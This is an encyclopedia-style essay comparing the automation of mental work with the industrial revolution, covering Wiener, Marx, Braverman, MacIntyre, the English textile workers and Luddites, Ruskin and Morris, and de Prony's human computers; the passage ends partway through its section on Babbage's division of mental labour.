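# Automation of mental and creative work compared with the industrial revolution

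## The claim that machines devalue thinking work

People have compared the automation of mental and creative work with the industrial revolution for almost as long as electronic computers have existed. Such work includes calculating, drawing, programming and proving theorems. The comparison usually comes with a warning that machines will do to people who think for a living what power looms did to handloom weavers, by destroying their craft and the community of people who practise and teach it. A craft here means a skill acquired by long practice, together with the standards by which practitioners judge good work.

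Norbert Wiener was the American mathematician who founded the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, he wrote that the first industrial revolution "was the devaluation of the human arm by the competition of machinery" and warned that the modern one was "similarly bound to devalue the human brain".

Wiener had an engineering reason and an economic one. A fast computing machine can take readings directly from thermometers or photoelectric cells, drive motors instead of printing numbers, and use strain gauges to monitor what the motors have done. Such a machine could control an automatic factory. He thought that only a lack of will stood in the way, since the work would take the kind of engineering effort that had gone into radar during the war.

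Economically, machine labour has most of the properties of slave labour, and Wiener held that anyone who competes with slave labour ends up working under the same economic conditions. He gave the example of the steam shovel: an American pick-and-shovel labourer could not live on any wage low enough to compete with it. If a machine moves earth at a cost of *c* dollars a ton and a man moves *q* tons a day, an employer will pay the man at most *c* × *q* dollars a day. Once that figure drops below the price of a day's food and shelter, he cannot make a living by digging, however hard he works.

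Wiener qualified this claim, writing that the brain would lose value "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". Skilled carpenters, mechanics and dressmakers had to some degree survived the first industrial revolution, and he thought skilled scientists and administrators might survive the second. The mathematicians' protests of 2026 have thrown that exemption into doubt. He feared for people of average ability or less, who would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy" once the change was complete. He did not explain why skilled dressmakers had survived the first revolution. He also did not claim to know whether relief from menial work would be good for people, but he objected to judging the machines only by the money they save.

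Wiener's remedy was a society built on values other than buying and selling. He took his warning to one or two senior people in the American trade unions, who were sympathetic but could do little about it. Some fifteen years later, he wrote that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural". But the argument covers only people who do the same task as the machine. Someone who repairs the steam shovel, or decides where it digs, may earn more because of it.

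### Four meanings of "devalue"

Wiener was talking about pay. People who complain that a machine has devalued their work often mean something else. They may mean that the job takes less skill than it did, and that they no longer use what they spent years learning. They may also mean that their skill brings them less respect, or that the work has lost its meaning for them.

Suppose a baker closes her shop and takes a job in a supermarket, where the dough arrives frozen and the oven runs a preset programme. Her wage goes up, and her neighbours, who remember the shop, still think her the best baker in town and ask her advice. But the job uses almost nothing of what she knows about flour and fermentation, and she finds the days empty. She could truthfully say either that the machines had devalued her work or that they hadn't, depending on whether she judged by skill and meaning or by pay and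 standing.

### Alienation

A century before Wiener, Karl Marx used the same word in the *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, where he wrote that "the devaluation of the world of men" kept pace with the rising value of the world of things. He argued that the more a worker produced, the cheaper he became. Marx called this condition alienation, or estrangement, and identified four aspects of it.

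Marx began with the product, which belongs to someone else and, as capital, becomes a power over the worker who made it. He then reasoned that a product only sums up the activity that made it, so if the product is alien to the worker, the activity must be too. The worker does not choose the work or grow through it, and he feels at home only when he is not doing it. Marx wrote that people shun such labour "like the plague" when nothing compels them to do it.

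The loss of human capacities follows from this. Animals build nests and dams to meet immediate needs. People can also make things they do not immediately need, to standards of their own choosing, including standards of beauty, and Marx thought this free and conscious making distinguishes humans from other species. Wage labour reduces it to a way of staying alive. Finally, workers become separated from other people. If the product and the activity do not belong to the worker, they belong to someone else, and each person comes to see others through his own position as a worker.

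Very little of this depends on machinery. Marx did complain that machines threw some workers back into barbarous kinds of labour and turned others into machines, but he located the trouble in who owned the product and who gave the orders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alienation* describes unalienated work much as many people would describe craft: people choose what they do, develop and use their powers in doing it, intend it to meet the needs of others, and are appreciated by those others.

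The main objection to the idea of alienation is that somebody has to decide which things belong together. An architect who no longer cares about buildings may well be alienated, but one who takes no interest in the constitutional ties between Niue and New Zealand, the encyclopedia's example, is not. To tell the cases apart, one needs a view of what an architect ought to care about, just as Marx needed a view of human nature. Gilabert's *Alienation, Freedom, and Dignity* lists essentialism and paternalism among the objections that have set the idea back, though Gilabert thinks a restated version can meet them. The paternalism objection is that a philosopher has no clear authority to tell a mill hand she is estranged if she says she is content.

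The American sociologist Robert Blauner tried to measure alienation. In *Alienation and Freedom* (1964) he divided it into powerlessness, meaninglessness, social isolation and self-estrangement. Dissent's review, *Alienation And Factory Workers*, credits him with preserving the social side of the term when it was coming to mean any vague malaise. Blauner found that alienation varied between industries according to the technology they used. He suggested that it had followed an inverted U over time, peaking with the assembly lines of the early twentieth century and then falling as industries automated. Graham Knight explains the reasoning behind the predicted fall. Mechanisation had split work into repetitive, unskilled tasks. A continuous-process machine, such as those in a chemical plant, recombines these tasks within itself, and the worker becomes a technical supervisor instead of a manual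 operator.

If Blauner was right, private ownership alone cannot explain workers' alienation, because privately owned factories differ a good deal in how alienated their workers are. But his measurements are hard to interpret. Textile workers showed little self-estrangement because, according to Dissent, their communities had never led them to expect control or self-expression at work. Printers, who came from a craft tradition, expected both. A low score may therefore reflect low expectations rather than good work. Blauner himself judged the typical modern worker to be "probably satisfied and self-estranged", and so conceded a good deal to Marx.

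Later research did not settle the matter. A study of blue-collar work by Hull, Friedman and Rogers appeared to refute the Marxist predictions, but Vallas and Yarrow (1987), in *Advanced Technology and Worker Alienation*, found several important limitations in its methods.

### Separating planning from doing

The most influential reply to Blauner's optimism came from Harry Braverman, who had trained as a coppersmith and worked in steel plants before he became a publisher. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, Braverman (1974) argued that modern management tends towards deskilling, which means redesigning work so that the people who do it need less skill. He reasoned that an employer buys a worker's time, not a fixed amount of work. As long as the workers understand the job better than the managers do, the workers decide how much gets done, so managers have to acquire that knowledge to gain control.

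Braverman took his account of how managers do this from Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who devised "scientific management" around 1900. Managers first collect what the workers know and reduce it to rules. They then move all the "brain work" from the shop floor to a planning department. Finally, they tell each worker what to do, how to do it and how long to take. Taylor did this to his own trade, machining. He identified twelve variables in cutting metal, including the hardness of the metal, the shape of the tool and the depth of the cut. He experimented for twenty-six years, recorded between 30,000 and 50,000 tests, and condensed the results into a kind of slide rule. His machinists then had to follow the instructions it produced, even when their own experience suggested otherwise.

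This also saved money, because splitting a task by difficulty lets an employer pay for scarce skill only where it is needed. Economists call this the Babbage principle, after the English mathematician Charles Babbage. Taylor said openly that he wanted men "of smaller calibre and attainments" at the machines because he could pay them less.

Pay does not always fall, at least at first. Labourers at the Bethlehem Steel Company were each loading about 12½ tons of pig iron a day. Taylor picked out a man he called Schmidt and had him load 47½ tons. Schmidt's daily wage rose from $1.15 to $1.85, about 60 per cent. In return, he had to lift, walk and sit down when a man with a watch told him to. Braverman adds that employers later cut such premiums whenever the labour market allowed.

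Braverman distinguished the split between conception and execution from the split between mental and manual labour, because once managers have moved mental work into an office, they divide that up as well. He argued that employers keep work divided because divided labour is cheaper, not because technology requires it. The assembly line, he noted, is hand work with a conveyor attached. A modern pin-making machine reunites the steps that Adam Smith described as the jobs of separate workers, and a group of people could in principle design, run and repair it among themselves.

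The chief objection to this claim is that it starts with skilled craftsmen and overlooks the unskilled labourers of their time. An American car worker recalled that his father, an upholsterer at Cadillac, could once take cloth, springs and tacks into a bare car and finish the interior alone. Then came cutting machines, sewing machines, and men who only tied springs. "Gradually he lost all the components of his trade," the son said. Paul Adler's *Towards Collaborative Interdependence* (2003) repeats this recollection and gives the upgrading theorists' reply. They point out that unskilled labourers far outnumbered such craftsmen, and that eight-year-old girls worked fifteen hours a day in the textile mills. The next generation's machine operators and clerks had less skill than the upholsterer but far more than most of the labourers they replaced. The share of American seventeen-year-olds who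 had finished high school rose from 6 per cent in 1900 to over 80 per cent a century later, and schooling continued to raise earnings, which suggests that people's jobs required at least some of it.

Braverman anticipated this argument. He wrote that citing the average is like a statistician with one foot in the fire and the other in ice water saying he is comfortable. He also distrusted the categories used to classify workers. In the 1930s a census official, Alba Edwards, put people who tended machines into a separate class, which people then read as "semi-skilled". This ranked truck drivers above teamsters, even though teamsters had to harness and manage a team of horses.

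Braverman was surely right about the labels, but they cannot explain why schooling kept raising earnings, nor do they account for the girls in the mills. Most likely, both accounts hold for different people, since the upholsterer lost a trade while many labourers' children moved up. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that Braverman himself called the crude deskilling thesis, in which skill falls everywhere and steadily, too simple.

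### Goods internal to a practice

Braverman more or less assumed that divided work is worse to do. Jane Addams, the American social reformer, had doubted this as early as 1902. In a passage that Adler quotes, she wrote that thirty-nine people making a coat in a spirit of teamwork might enjoy it more than the solitary tailor did, much as a boy prefers baseball to handball by himself. Judging between these views requires some account of what makes an activity worth doing apart from what it pays.

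In *After Virtue*, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre uses chess to distinguish external goods from internal ones. He imagines teaching the game to a clever seven-year-old who doesn't want to learn it but badly wants candy. As long as candy is the only reward, the child has every reason to cheat. With time, the child may come to want what chess itself offers, such as the sharpening of a particular kind of strategic imagination, and from then on he would defeat only himself by cheating. Candy is an external good, like money, prestige and status, which people can always get in some other way. The internal goods of chess come only from playing it or a game like it.

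In *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), MacIntyre called activities with such goods practices. A practice is a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, and people who try to meet those standards extend their abilities and their idea of what the activity is for. He counted physics, history, painting, music, architecture, farming and chess as practices, but not bricklaying or planting turnips.

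The distinction between internal and external goods explains how a machine could leave an activity's external rewards in place while removing its internal goods. *Missing the point?* (2026), from the University of Edinburgh, applies it to students who use generative AI uncritically, who may keep the credential but lose the judgement that the work was meant to form. A machine may also eliminate the income from a practice but leave its internal goods untouched for anyone who still has the time to pursue them. That condition matters because practices exist alongside institutions, which Tom Angier (2023), in a chapter on *After Virtue*, describes as formal organisations built to pursue external goods. A conservatory or a university department, for example, needs money to train anybody.

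MacIntyre's account is weakest where it separates practices from other work. He counts architecture as a practice but not bricklaying. Yet Taylor once testified that he had no doubt that bricklayers, over four thousand years, had many times discovered every method that his associate Frank Gilbreth worked out in years of study, which makes bricklaying sound much like a practice. MacIntyre said that the precise range of practices was not of the first importance at that stage of his argument, but it matters for anyone asking what automation destroys, because it determines whose loss counts. A programmer may consider her work a practice even if her employer does not. Evidence is also hard to assess, because the people best placed to report on the internal goods of a craft usually have an income from it to defend.

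### What to ask of each case

These disagreements come down to questions that one can put to a weaver, a musician, a chess player or a mathematician.

- **Pay.** What did the work earn before and after the machine, for people already in the trade and for those who joined later?
- **Numbers.** How many people still did it? An average wage can hold up simply because the worst-paid have left.
- **Skill.** Did the job come to need less skill or a different skill, and did the same people have the new one?
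- **Control.** Who set the pace and the method, and who owned the machine?
- **Training.** How did newcomers learn, particularly if the machine took over the easy tasks on which beginners used to practise?
- **Ties between practitioners.** Did they go on working together, teaching and judging one another's work?
- **Users.** What did everybody else gain, in price, quality or access, and would they have given it up to keep the craft as it was?

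## Textile workers in the English industrial revolution

To make a piece of woollen cloth in 1770, a spinner twisted loose fibre into yarn, a weaver crossed the yarn on a loom, and a cropper trimmed the surface smooth. Cotton needed only spinning and weaving. Machines took over all three jobs between about 1770 and 1850, but at different times and from very different groups of workers. Most hand spinners were women working at home, in almost every county. Handloom weavers also worked at home, often as whole families, and a large share of them lived in Lancashire. Croppers were a few thousand well-paid men, many of them in the West Riding of Yorkshire. Spinners and weavers earned a piece rate, a payment for each pound of yarn or length of cloth. A shilling (s) was twelve pence (d), and a pound (£) was twenty shillings.

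### Hand spinners

A hand spinner drew out the fibres while her wheel twisted them, and had to keep the thread even. Finer yarn took more skill and more time. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, reject the common view that the work was easy and that women could easily combine it with minding children. Using the books of workhouses, spinning schools and merchants, they estimate that a spinner finished about two and a half pounds of wool a week, well below the pound a day that commentators of the time assumed.

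Spinners were poorly paid even before machines arrived, with most earning 3d or 4d a day. Humphries and Schneider found that wages in account books were about a third lower than those reported by travellers and pamphleteers, even after allowing for the date, the fibre and the spinner's age and sex. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, reports that pay in the Eastern Counties fell from 7d or 8d a day to 4d over forty years. If the account books are right, few spinners had ever earned 8d, and most lost less than those figures suggest.

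James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, invented in the 1760s, turned sixteen spindles, while a spinning wheel turned one. According to the University of Warwick's *Cotton and the Industrial Revolution*, the jenny produced about three times as much a day as a wheel. Richard Arkwright's water frame and Samuel Crompton's mule followed, and spinning moved into mills. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand had taken more than 50,000 hours. It took 2,000 hours with the mule in 1780 and 300 with the power-assisted mules of about 1795, according to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024).

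Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8 per cent of the British population, were spinning by hand around 1770. The textile factories that replaced them employed less than 1 per cent of the population in 1851, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Nobody collected unemployment figures, so Schneider compared what observers wrote about women's work around 1770 with what parishes told the Poor Law Commissioners in the 1830s. Of 1,563 parishes that replied, 34 per cent reported little or only irregular work for women, and 14 per cent reported none. Of the places that appear in both sources, more than two-fifths had spinning around 1770 and none reported it in the 1830s.

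Acemoglu and Johnson treat the same machines as a fairly benign case. Cheap yarn created work for weavers, many former spinners took up weaving, and after riots in 1779 Lancashire workers stopped attacking spinning machines. Their account may well be right for Lancashire, but a farm labourer's wife in Suffolk couldn't easily move there. The first mills stood beside rivers in places such as the Peak District. Their owners wanted children and young women more than whole families, so many took orphans from the workhouses. Humphries and Schneider (2018) point out in *Stranded spinsters* that mill pay in the 1790s was probably twice what a hand spinner had earned, but few of the women who had lost their spinning work could get jobs in the mills.

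Farms were also hiring fewer people in these years, so spinning machines did not cause some of the lost work. Still, parishes often mentioned spinning without being asked. Women had spun in the seasons when there was no field work, and their earnings had kept families off poor relief. Humphries and Schneider argue that the household with a single male earner arose partly because women lost this work, at a time when few men earned enough to support a household.

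### Handloom weavers

Machine-spun yarn ruined the hand spinners but made the weavers prosperous for about twenty years. At the height of this prosperity, between 1780 and 1800, a weaver reportedly earned 40 shillings for four days' work. He pressed treadles to part the lengthwise threads, sent a shuttle through the gap and beat each new thread into place. Anyone could learn to weave plain calico in a few weeks, and children of eight or ten wove it. Patterned cloth took more skill and paid better. Acemoglu and Johnson call the weavers skilled artisans in one passage and say in another that the trade needed little expertise. Each description fits some weavers.

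Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but the early models were hardly faster than a hand weaver. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two power looms could weave up to fifteen times as much as a hand weaver working at home.

These looms could lower the pay of a weaver who had never seen one. He usually worked for a merchant, who gave him yarn and sold the finished cloth in the same market as the mills. The merchant could pay him only what was left of the selling price after yarn, other costs and profit. Suppose a piece sold for 20s, with 12s covering those items and 8s going to the weaver. If the mills then cut their price by a tenth, the merchant had to sell at 18s. He still needed 12s for yarn, other costs and profit, so the weaver's piece rate fell by a quarter, from 8s to 6s.

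John Makin, a manufacturer in Bolton, told Parliament what weavers were paid for cambric, a common cotton cloth. A piece took about a week to weave and paid 8s 6d in 1825 and 5s 6d in 1830. To earn 8s 6d a week at the 1830 rate, a weaver had to finish slightly more than one and a half pieces, so a sixty-hour week grew to ninety-three hours. If thousands of weavers did the same, they put half as much cloth again on the market and drove the price down further. The costs of keeping a loom did not fall in step with the rate, and the weaver paid about 1s 4d in expenses out of his 5s 6d.

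By the 1830s, people generally believed that weavers worked fourteen to sixteen hours a day, six days a week, but it is hard to know how many actually did. Several manufacturers put the total closer to sixty hours a week, with very long days followed by idle ones.

The number of weavers kept growing while the rate fell. The table lists Makin's rates alongside employment figures that the statistician George Wood compiled and Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce.

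| Year | Rate for a piece of cambric, Bolton | Handloom weavers | Factory weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 22s 0d | 184,000 | few |
| 1813 | 15s 0d | 212,000 | 3,000 |
| 1820 | 9s 0d | 240,000 | 11,000 |
| 1825 | 8s 6d | 240,000 | 49,000 |
| 1831 | 5s 6d | 240,000 | 56,000 |
| 1833 | 5s 6d | 213,000 | 75,000 |

Lower rates gave families a reason to weave more cloth, so they put a wife or child to work at another loom. Newcomers also kept entering the trade because it was easy to learn. Soldiers took it up after the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815, as did Irish linen weavers who had lost their work. Leaving the trade was harder because the mills had few jobs before the 1820s, and their owners preferred women and children, whom they could pay less. According to the local-history site Cottontown, owners who had installed power looms often kept some hand weavers and laid them off first when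 trade was bad.

Some weavers also stayed because they hated the idea of working in a mill. The historian David Landes attributed the slow decline to the "obstinacy and tenacity" of men who would not exchange independence for better pay. That probably explains why some were still weaving in the 1830s, but before then there were too few mill jobs for most weavers to have that choice. Afterwards the number of weavers fell quickly, to 40,000 in 1850 and 3,000 in 1862.

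The power loom cannot account for the whole fall in pay. Makin's rate had been 33s 3d in 1795. It fell from 22s to 9s between 1806 and 1820, when the mills still employed only 11,000 weavers, compared with 240,000 at handlooms. Overcrowding and the disruption of trade look like larger causes of this collapse than the power loom, although Acemoglu and Johnson link it to the loom. In the slump after the wars, the rate halved from 24s in 1814 to 12s in 1816. Makin told Parliament that much the same would have happened without the power loom, though as an employer of hand weavers he had an interest in saying so. The power loom mattered far more after the early 1820s, because it prevented any recovery in pay.

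Whatever the causes, the weavers' poverty was severe. A family of six near Colne could earn 52s a week in 1814 and 12s in 1833. After paying for looms and rent, they had 46s 9d left in 1814 and 7s 9d in 1833. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1835 that a weaver's weekly wage had bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds by the early 1820s, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

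### Croppers and Luddites

Croppers had the most skill to lose. After workers had washed and thickened woollen cloth at a fulling mill, a cropper raised its loose fibres into a nap and cut the nap level. His shears were four feet long and weighed 40 pounds, according to Spartacus Educational's *Cloth Dressers*, and a slip could spoil a valuable piece. One machine, the gig mill, raised the nap, and another, the shearing frame, held the shears and cut it. An early frame did the work of four men, according to the website Songs from the Age of Steam.

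A Tudor statute had banned gig mills. The croppers spent years asking Parliament to enforce the ban, but Parliament suspended the old woollen laws and then repealed them in 1809. By the trade's own count, Yorkshire had 5 gig mills in 1806 and 72 in 1817. Of 3,378 croppers in 1817, 1,170 had no work and 1,445 had only part-time work. By the 1820s few croppers could find any work. Figures for their pay are scarcer.

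In February 1811, framework knitters around Nottingham began entering workshops at night to disable the frames used to knit stockings. They claimed to follow a General Ned Ludd, who did not exist, and so became known as Luddites. The stocking frame had been invented more than two hundred years earlier, and the knitters used it themselves. They were angry that employers had broken a wage agreement. They also objected to employers who hired people without an apprenticeship or sold cheap stockings cut from wide cloth and sewn together. At first they only pulled out the jack wires, without which a frame would not work, and often hid them in churches. When that failed, they smashed the frames.

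Luddites in Lancashire attacked power looms and the mills that housed them, amid food riots and political unrest. In Yorkshire, the croppers attacked shearing frames. History Today's *Yorkshire’s Luddites* describes their largest attack, on the night of 11 April 1812, when between 130 and 150 men marched on Rawfolds Mill. The owner, William Cartwright, had been sleeping there for six weeks behind reinforced doors, with spiked rollers and vitriol ready for intruders. He had five soldiers and four workmen with him. They fired about 140 rounds in twenty minutes. The attackers failed to break in, and two of them died of their wounds. Just over two weeks later, four men ambushed and fatally shot another mill owner, William Horsfall.

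The government responded with troops, spies and executions. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime, despite Lord Byron's speech in the House of Lords defending the Nottingham knitters. The government sent more than 4,000 soldiers to Yorkshire. In January 1813 a special court at York sentenced three men to death for Horsfall's murder on the evidence of the fourth attacker, and they were hanged 36 hours later. Fourteen more men were later hanged in a single day. The last large attack came in 1816, when Luddites broke more than fifty lace machines at John Heathcoat's factory in Loughborough. Heathcoat then moved his business to Devon.

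The Luddites objected to the use of machinery by employers who cut rates or got round the customs of the trade, not to machinery in general. *Yorkshire's Luddites* nevertheless describes them as a privileged minority who defended their position at the expense of everyone who bought cloth. There is some truth in this, at least for the croppers, who wanted to keep a well-paid skill scarce. It fits the Lancashire weavers badly, since many of them could barely feed their families in 1812.

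### Whether a way of life was lost

In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), E. P. Thompson set out to rescue the cropper and the handloom weaver from "the enormous condescension of posterity". He granted that their crafts may have been dying and their plots foolhardy. But they, unlike later historians, had lived through the change, and he thought it wrong to judge people only by how events turned out.

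Thompson's case about the weavers rests more on how they lived and worked than on their wages. In a passage that Acemoglu and Johnson quote, he describes a household with young children winding bobbins, older ones checking the cloth for faults, and the mother taking a turn at the loom between other jobs. They could talk and sing as they worked and eat when they chose. A weaver who entered a mill worked to a bell under an overseer. Thompson wrote that he fell "from a self-motivated man, however poor, to a servant or a 'hand'". So even a better-paid mill hand had lost control of his day, some of his standing, and much of the meaning of his work.

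Much about the weaver's household was worse than Thompson's picture of it. In Manchester many weavers worked in damp cellars. Children wove from the age of eight under a father who needed their output to pay the rent and could overwork them as a mill owner could. Plain weaving was also monotonous. Manufacturers complained that weavers stole yarn and sold it for food or drink, and used the thefts to justify paying them less.

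Many of the weavers were also quite new to this way of life. There were 108,000 handloom weavers in 1788 and more than twice as many by 1820, so a large number had entered the trade during or after the boom. Spinning machines had caused that boom, and they had already ended a way of life for women. Still, people can lose something worth having even if they have had it for only one generation, and these objections weaken Thompson's point about the family more than his point about control of the working day.

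Cheaper cloth benefited millions of people, who could afford cotton clothes that they could wash and change, but the gain to each household was modest. Clothing took up about 8 per cent of a working family's spending in the budgets that the economic historian Robert Allen used for his price index, so halving its price would save the family about 4 per cent. That made up for very little of the loss to a weaver whose income had fallen by three-quarters. Many of the people who benefited lived abroad, since cotton goods made up 42 per cent of British exports by value in 1814–16.

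### Engels' pause

Allen argued in a 2009 article that workers other than the weavers also gained little for about two generations. By his figures, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 per cent. He called this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. From 1840 to 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 per cent while output per worker rose by 90 per cent.

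Allen argues that new machines made capital scarce and profitable. A growing share of income therefore went to the owners, who saved much of it and built more mills. Wages began to keep pace with output only after the owners had built up a large stock of capital.

The economic historian Gregory Clark estimates that real wages rose by 51 per cent between 1815 and 1851, compared with 25 per cent in Allen's series. The two largely agree about how much money people earned, so their disagreement is about prices, especially the price of bread. Clark calculated the price of bread from the price of wheat because he suspected that the quality of loaves had declined. Allen used recorded prices for a standard loaf whose quality was defined by law. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen, who seems to have the better evidence on this point. In both series, handloom weavers' real wages collapsed between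 1806 and 1820.

It is less certain that machinery caused the pause. Wars and poor harvests made food expensive in these decades, and the population grew faster than ever before, which would have held wages down in any case. Money wages also don't reflect living conditions in mill towns. In parts of Manchester, 7,095 people shared thirty-three privies. *The Condition of England and the Standard of Living*, a study of cotton workers in the north-west, finds that power-loom weavers needed substantially higher pay to compensate for urban rents and sanitation. Including handloom weavers, it finds no improvement for the industry's workers as a whole until the 1840s.

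David Ricardo, the leading economist of the time, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy* saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress influenced him, though no one has identified when it did.

### New skills in the mill

The American economist James Bessen has argued that power-loom weaving took skill, contrary to the usual account in which unskilled girls replaced skilled men. When a thread broke, the loom stopped or spoiled the cloth, so the weaver had to spot trouble early, mend the thread quickly and restart the loom, all while watching her other looms. New weavers took months to become good at this.

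In *More Machines, Better Machines … or Better Workers?* (2012), Bessen asked why output per weaver rose so much in nineteenth-century American cotton mills. He separated the effect of new inventions from the effect of weavers needing less time for each loom, and found that better workers accounted for much of the growth. In 1842, for example, the mills at Lowell, Massachusetts, moved their weavers from two looms to three. Many weavers called this overwork, and it was surely harder, but a beginner could not have run three looms however hard they tried.

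Bessen also argues that pay lagged behind skill because each mill at first used its own machines and methods, so an experienced weaver could not easily take her skills to a rival. Once mills used similar technology, others would pay for her experience, and her own employer had to match them.

His evidence comes from American mills, which relied on different workers from those in Lancashire but whose looms posed much the same problems. It undermines the idea that mechanisation simply removed skill from weaving. The new skill was little comfort to a fifty-year-old hand weaver in Bolton, because the people who learned it were mostly younger than he was, and many were women.

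### Ruskin and Morris

Wages were rising by the 1850s, and the decade's best-known attack on industrial work had little to do with pay. It was "The Nature of Gothic", a chapter of *The Stones of Venice* (1853) by the art critic John Ruskin. He wrote of the division of labour: "It is not, truly speaking, the labour that is divided; but the men." Ruskin admired the rough carving on medieval cathedrals because he took its faults as signs that the carver had been free to invent. He reasoned that a buyer who insists on a perfect finish forces the worker to copy a pattern exactly, and that a man who only copies stops using his mind.

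Ruskin's example was glass beads. Workers drew the glass into rods, and other men sat all day chopping the rods into pieces, their hands shaking in time with the work. Ruskin argued that nobody needed the beads and that making them took no thought, and he told his readers to stop buying such things. Marx had blamed alienation on who owned the product, but Ruskin put much of the blame on customers for wanting smooth, identical goods.

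He probably judged the Middle Ages too favourably, since many people on a medieval building site hauled stone. The handloom weavers are also a problem for his argument, because doing an entire job oneself does not guarantee that it will exercise the mind. A calico weaver made a whole piece of cloth without a foreman, but still spent the day throwing the same shuttle.

William Morris, a poet and designer, read Ruskin as a student at Oxford and tried to put the idea into practice. In 1861 he and some friends founded a firm that made furniture, stained glass and, later, textiles. Morris taught himself old crafts before he asked others to practise them. He worked with vegetable dyes until his hands were blue, and he spent more than 500 hours weaving his first tapestry. At Merton Abbey, near London, his workers wove on handlooms and printed cotton from carved wooden blocks. His Kelmscott Press,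 which he started in 1891, printed books on hand presses, including an edition of "The Nature of Gothic".

Few people could afford the results. The press's edition of Chaucer cost £20 in 1896, about half a year's pay for a farm labourer. Morris knew this, and reportedly complained to one client that he spent his life "ministering to the swinish luxury of the rich". His workshops did not fully meet Ruskin's standard either, since most of the weavers and printers carried out designs by Morris or his colleagues.

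Morris became a socialist in the 1880s, partly because of this problem. He concluded that handmade goods would remain luxuries as long as most people were poor, and that no workshop could change that by itself. He wanted to keep machines for the work that nobody could enjoy. His firm sold hand-knotted carpets, and machine-woven ones for customers with less to spend.

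## Calculation as factory work, from de Prony's tables to electronic computers

Until about 1945, a "computer" was a person who did arithmetic for a living. Observatories, navies, insurance offices and armies employed them for almost two centuries, and came to divide up their work much as mill owners divided up the making of cloth. Electronic machines then took over nearly all of it in about twenty years. Adding columns of figures all day seems like the kind of work that Morris would have left to machines, and people often cite this as harmless automation because few mathematicians wanted to do the arithmetic again.

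### De Prony's logarithm tables

Logarithm tables let people such as navigators multiply two numbers by looking up their logarithms, adding them, and finding the number whose logarithm was the total. In 1793 the French revolutionary government asked Gaspard de Prony, the engineer in charge of its land survey, for new tables to go with its decimal measures. It wanted the logarithms of all whole numbers up to 200,000, as well as trigonometric tables. De Prony realised that even with three or four skilled helpers he would not live to finish them.

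De Prony said that he noticed Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* outside a bookshop, opened it at the chapter on how pin makers divide their work, and decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way. He added that his lectures at the École Polytechnique had prepared him for the idea. The school did not yet exist, so he may have embellished the story later.

De Prony organised the work in three tiers. At the top, five or six mathematicians, including Adrien-Marie Legendre, chose the formulas. Below them, seven or eight people who knew a good deal of mathematics used the formulas to calculate starting values, prepared sheets for the human computers and checked their results. The computers at the bottom only added and subtracted, and nine-tenths of them reportedly knew no other arithmetic.

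The method of differences let them manage with so little. The table below shows the method for the squares. First differences are the gaps between consecutive squares, and second differences are the gaps between consecutive first differences.

| Number | Square | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | | |

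The second difference is always 2. To extend the table, a computer adds 2 to 9, which gives 11, and then adds 11 to 25, which gives 36. The next two additions give 13 and 49. He never multiplies, and he doesn't need to know that the numbers are squares.

The differences of logarithms never become exactly constant, but over a short stretch they come very close. For the logarithms of 1,000 to 1,004, for example, the third differences disagree only in the twelfth decimal place. The middle tier could therefore calculate a few values from the formulas and leave the computers to fill in the rest by addition. One error would carry into every later line in the stretch, so two workshops did all the calculations separately and compared their results.

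The historian of science Lorraine Daston (2017) reports in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* that each human computer did about a thousand additions or subtractions a day. De Prony said that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the people of "the most limited intelligence". He put the number of computers at sixty or eighty, and later at 150 to 200, but the office's staff list for late 1795 has only eighteen computers and checkers. According to a popular story, they were hairdressers who lost their work when the Revolution changed the fashion in hair, but perhaps only two or three of them were. One computer, Louis Saget, claimed to produce 200 logarithms a day and complained that he earned 2,600 francs when the others earned 3,400; de Prony gave him 3,000.

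De Prony's workers finished the tables in about 1796, filling seventeen large volumes. Nobody published the tables in full, and few people used them. *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française* (2012) treats the project as a white elephant that consumed large resources.

### Babbage on mental labour

The tables had more influence as an example of management. In 1832 Charles Babbage, in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures*, used them to argue that employers could divide mental labour as profitably as manual labour. He compared de Prony to someone setting up a cotton mill, who designs the machinery, hires engineers to build it, and then hires many less skilled people to run it.

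Babbage had worked out the savings from his own figures for pin making. Ten people spent 7.7 hours in total on a pound of pins, and their wages came to just under 13d. More than six of those hours went on putting heads on the pins and sticking them into paper, which women did for 1s 3d or 1s 6d a day. The best-paid man, who coated the pins with tin, earned 6s a day. One man making the whole pound would need enough skill to do the tinning, so he would expect 6s a day for all the work. Even if he worked as fast as the specialists, his wages would come to about 46d, more than three and a half times as much.

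This is the Babbage principle, and it applied equally to calculating logarithms. In the winter of 1795–96, de Prony's office paid a section chief 7,500 francs a year and a computer 3,750. If people of the chief's rank had done the adding, that part of the wage bill would have doubled.

Babbage's own table gives some reason to doubt his assumption that a wage measures skill. The man who tinned the pins earned twice as much as the woman who worked the same hours with him, and for straightening wire a woman earned 1s a day and a girl 6d. Some of the saving must have come from hiring people whom employers could pay less regardless of skill, and the later history of human computing supports this.

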